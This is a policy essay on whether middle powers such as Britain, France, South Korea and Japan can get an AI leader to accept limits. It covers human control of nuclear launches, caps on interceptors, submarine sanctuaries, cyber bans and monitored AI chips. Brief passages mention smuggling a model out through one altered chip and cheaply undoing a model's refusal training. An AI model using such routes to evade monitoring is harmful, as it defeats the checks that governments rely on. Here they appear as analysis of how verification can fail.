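A middle power that cannot safely attack an AI leader's data centres might still persuade the leader to accept limits. Most nuclear states have so far accepted one principle, that a human should decide whether to fire their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements to this effect by seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea.

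### How the pledge spread

Britain made the earliest national statement on the list in June 2022, when it promised that its political leaders would always control its nuclear weapons, whatever AI it used, and urged other nuclear states to make similar commitments. Two months later Britain, France and the United States told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to make the same promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

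Middle powers ran most of the wider talks. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed the Seoul document, which repeated the 2022 promise, but China did not. In Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

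In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on two resolutions about military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced one on military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, saying that it could lead to centralised global control of the technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Mexico led the drafting of the other resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control over nuclear command systems.

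The table takes its vote counts from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Step | Middle powers behind it | Who opposed it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of June and August 2022 | Britain; then Britain and France with the United States | No vote |
| Military AI summits, 2023–2026 | Netherlands, South Korea, Spain | China in 2024; China and the United States in 2026 |
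| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | None | No vote |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Netherlands, South Korea | Israel, along with the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025: 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | Mexico, Austria, Kazakhstan and others | Britain, France and Israel voted against, as did the United States, Russia and North Korea; Japan, India, Pakistan and China abstained |
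| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | None | No vote |

Britain and France voted against a resolution whose main demand resembled their own 2022 promise. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, the three countries repeated the promise and objected that the resolution included too little about the benefits of AI. Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the Assembly before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves, according to the Singaporean analysis *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026). RSIS suspects that the nuclear states did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their behaviour. The resolution also goes further than the promise by urging the nuclear states to publish policies on how they keep control.

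Japan abstained, saying it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear states, which rejected it anyway (both in United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

The nuclear states restated their positions on human control around the time of the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role. In November, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for talks that included no middle power. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

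### What the pledge leaves out

In American usage, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if it cannot attack until a person has selected and authorised the target. It has a human "on the loop" if it acts by itself but a person can intervene. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into treaties because international law does not define them.

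Biden and Xi's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could detect an attack, judge the warning genuine and recommend a response, and a president who agreed after one minute would still have kept the promise. The 2022 wording is broader, since "informing" a decision presumably includes warning and intelligence, but nobody has said how much a person must check. Shanahan worries most about AI in systems next to nuclear command, such as software that analyses images. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped a report they were reading, so he wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

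AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was easy to make because neither would ever have let a machine decide. The pledge still has some value because it discourages automatic retaliation systems, which Rendall and colleagues think might tempt weaker states that are losing ground. It therefore mainly restrains the side that fears losing its weapons. A state that leads in AI could keep a person in charge of every launch while using AI to track the French submarine, guide interceptors and break into the French command network.

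Britain gives up almost nothing by pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Its system of letters of last resort already depends on a submarine captain carrying out the Prime Minister's written instructions, and automating the launch order would barely improve the odds of retaliation.

### Counting interceptors

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellites, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Interceptors have been capped before, by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory or putting interceptors in orbit. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one site. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Britain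 and France were not parties to the treaty, but it kept almost every Soviet city outside Moscow open to their missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002.

The most important limit for a small nuclear force would be on interceptors in orbit. By the earlier estimate, a leader would need about 14,400 of them to stop all sixteen missiles from one submarine, and about 7,200 to stop half. If a treaty allowed 1,000, about two would be within reach of the submarine at any moment, enough to stop one missile. Inspectors could therefore miss hundreds of hidden interceptors without putting the deterrent at risk.

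Ground radars can count satellites but cannot easily show what is inside them. A leading state could hide interceptors in a large communications constellation, and SpaceX already operates one with thousands of satellites. Inspectors at the launch site could check for interceptors, but governments would be very reluctant to show them their spy satellites.

### Submarine searches and cyber attacks

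Receivers on the ground can record the pulses of radar satellites, so other states could count the satellites in use. Agreeing on a cap would be harder than checking it, because shipping companies and disaster agencies use the same images, and middle powers need them to see an invasion coming.

During the Cold War, researchers proposed sanctuaries, areas of ocean in which each side would promise not to hunt the other's missile submarines. A sanctuary would help only if the leader kept its word. If Britain confined its submarine to a sanctuary of one million square kilometres, a leader that cheated could sweep the area with a hundred sonar ships in two days, compared with 19 days for ten million square kilometres.

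A ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command would be the hardest of these limits to verify, because there is nothing to count. A hacker who has broken in to read messages can often block them too, so spying and preparing an attack look much the same. A partial model is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of the sites every January. Similar lists of forbidden networks would show a rival what to avoid, but would also help it choose targets if it meant to cheat. The ban might still be worth having, because a government caught inside a launch network could no longer call it ordinary espionage.

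### Guarantees built into chips

Treaties on known weapons do not cover weapons that AI has yet to invent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to every advanced AI chip. The processor would report what the chip had computed, or refuse to run forbidden computations. A state could then offer what the paper calls a sovereignty guarantee, such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

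They think governments could restrict foreseeable technologies, such as advanced missile defence, without special chips. To rule out unforeseen ones, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system. That becomes less far-fetched if AI running on monitored chips does most of the research. But a chip cannot easily detect what its calculations are for. A chip controlling a drone, for example, can hardly detect whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

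Inspectors would also have to catch chips that a manufacturer had secretly altered. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished chip in 1,000. If a cheat slips n altered chips into production, the chance that the inspectors test at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. A cheater would need many altered chips to train a new model, but might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system. The inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of testing that chip.

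Rivals would also suspect each other of hiding flaws in the design. One remedy is a chip that contains a processor from each of two opposing blocs and locks if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust such a chip unless the blocs colluded, which makes the idea attractive to middle powers.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the simpler measure of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI model should behave. They regard this as more a signal than a guarantee, because anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. They also cite an estimate that the chip technology might take several years to develop.

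Aarne and Petrie warn that if lagging states accept a promise that covers only foreseeable weapons, they may be far poorer and weaker by the time new weapons appear. They might do better to push early for a guarantee of the balance of power, such as a cap on computing or shared access to the best models. Leading states would much prefer the narrower promise. Britain and France could accept it for longer than South Korea and Japan, which have no deterrent of their own for it to protect. For countries without a deterrent, Aarne and Petrie suggest a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons.

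### Would the leader sign?

Pimpale doubts that a state leading in AI would sign such an agreement. He argues that arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up, and that the leader has no reason to join a treaty that benefits only the state behind it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly describes the Cold War treaties as efforts to limit whatever made both sides less stable. Recent diplomacy fits his argument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition weakened November's agreement on autonomous weapons.

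A state that does not yet know whether it will lead has more reason to sign. Suppose a government thinks it has a chance p of leading. Without a treaty it would gain G if it led and lose S if its rival did. With a treaty neither would happen. Signing makes sense if

S ÷ G > p ÷ (1 − p)

At even odds, the loss only has to be larger than the gain. At 80% it has to be four times as large, and at 95% nineteen times. Pimpale's objection therefore grows stronger as the lead becomes clearer, so the best time to negotiate is before the lead is clear.

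Patell and Guest argue that even a clear leader benefits from showing that it would not use its AI to threaten other states' survival, because a rival that expects domination may start a war to prevent it. They call this strategy restraint. The reassurance can be partial, because the rival will be unsure about several things. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10%. If China would go to war to escape any risk above 8%, lowering the chance that the United States would destroy the Chinese state from 40% to 30% would reduce the overall risk to 7.5%, which would be enough to keep the peace.

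Even that modest change is hard to bring about. Expensive gestures prove little, because an aggressive leading state would make the same gestures as a peaceful one, and has more to gain from avoiding war until it is ready. A public promise puts the leading state's reputation at stake, but it may not need a good reputation once it dominates the world. A later president may also want different things. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would forfeit assets if it broke its word, but admit that the assets might be worth less than world domination.

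Their argument rebuts Pimpale for China and Russia. It is much weaker for middle powers, because few of them could start a preventive war that the United States would fear. An American president would negotiate mainly with Beijing and Moscow. NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) predicts that American plans for missile defence will end in either a costly arms race or an arrangement among the United States, China and Russia.

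Britain and France might still benefit from a limit on missile defence, as they did from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a limit that reassures China could be useless to Britain and France. The table assumes that the leader has a national missile defence, fires two interceptors at each warhead, always hits and is never fooled by decoys.

| Interceptors allowed | Warheads the leader could stop | Left from a Chinese salvo of 400 | Left from a British salvo of 40 |
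|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 380 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 350 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

China might accept a limit of 400, but Britain would need one below 80. Britain has faced this problem before, when it built Chevaline to get past a defence that the 1972 treaty had already limited.

### What middle powers can offer

Britain and France could offer to cap their nuclear arsenals in return for a cap on interceptors. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Russia has long wanted any successor to count British and French forces. France, however, is adding warheads and keeping the total secret.

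South Korea and Japan could offer to remain without nuclear weapons, which the United States and China both want. Any scheme for monitoring chips would also be hard to run without the factories in South Korea and Taiwan and the Dutch and Japanese companies that equip and supply them, since inspectors would have to work on the production lines. These countries could make the guarantee processors a condition of supply, but they would have this leverage only while the leader still needs their chips.

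Smaller contributions include expertise in verification. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against it, citing the cost.

Little public evidence suggests that fear of an AI lead has led any middle power to support limits on counterforce technologies. The governments that explained their votes on Mexico's resolution talked about errors, accidents and the benefits of AI, not about one state getting too far ahead. In March 2026, Macron cited improving missile defences as a reason for more French warheads.

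The votes on space weapons show the same pattern. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to urge work on a Chinese and Russian draft treaty that would ban weapons in orbit, including the interceptors that most threaten a small submarine force. Britain and France voted against. Western governments have reasonably objected that nobody could verify the ban and that it would not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Britain has instead promoted UN talks on responsible behaviour in space, which would not limit how many interceptors a state could put there.
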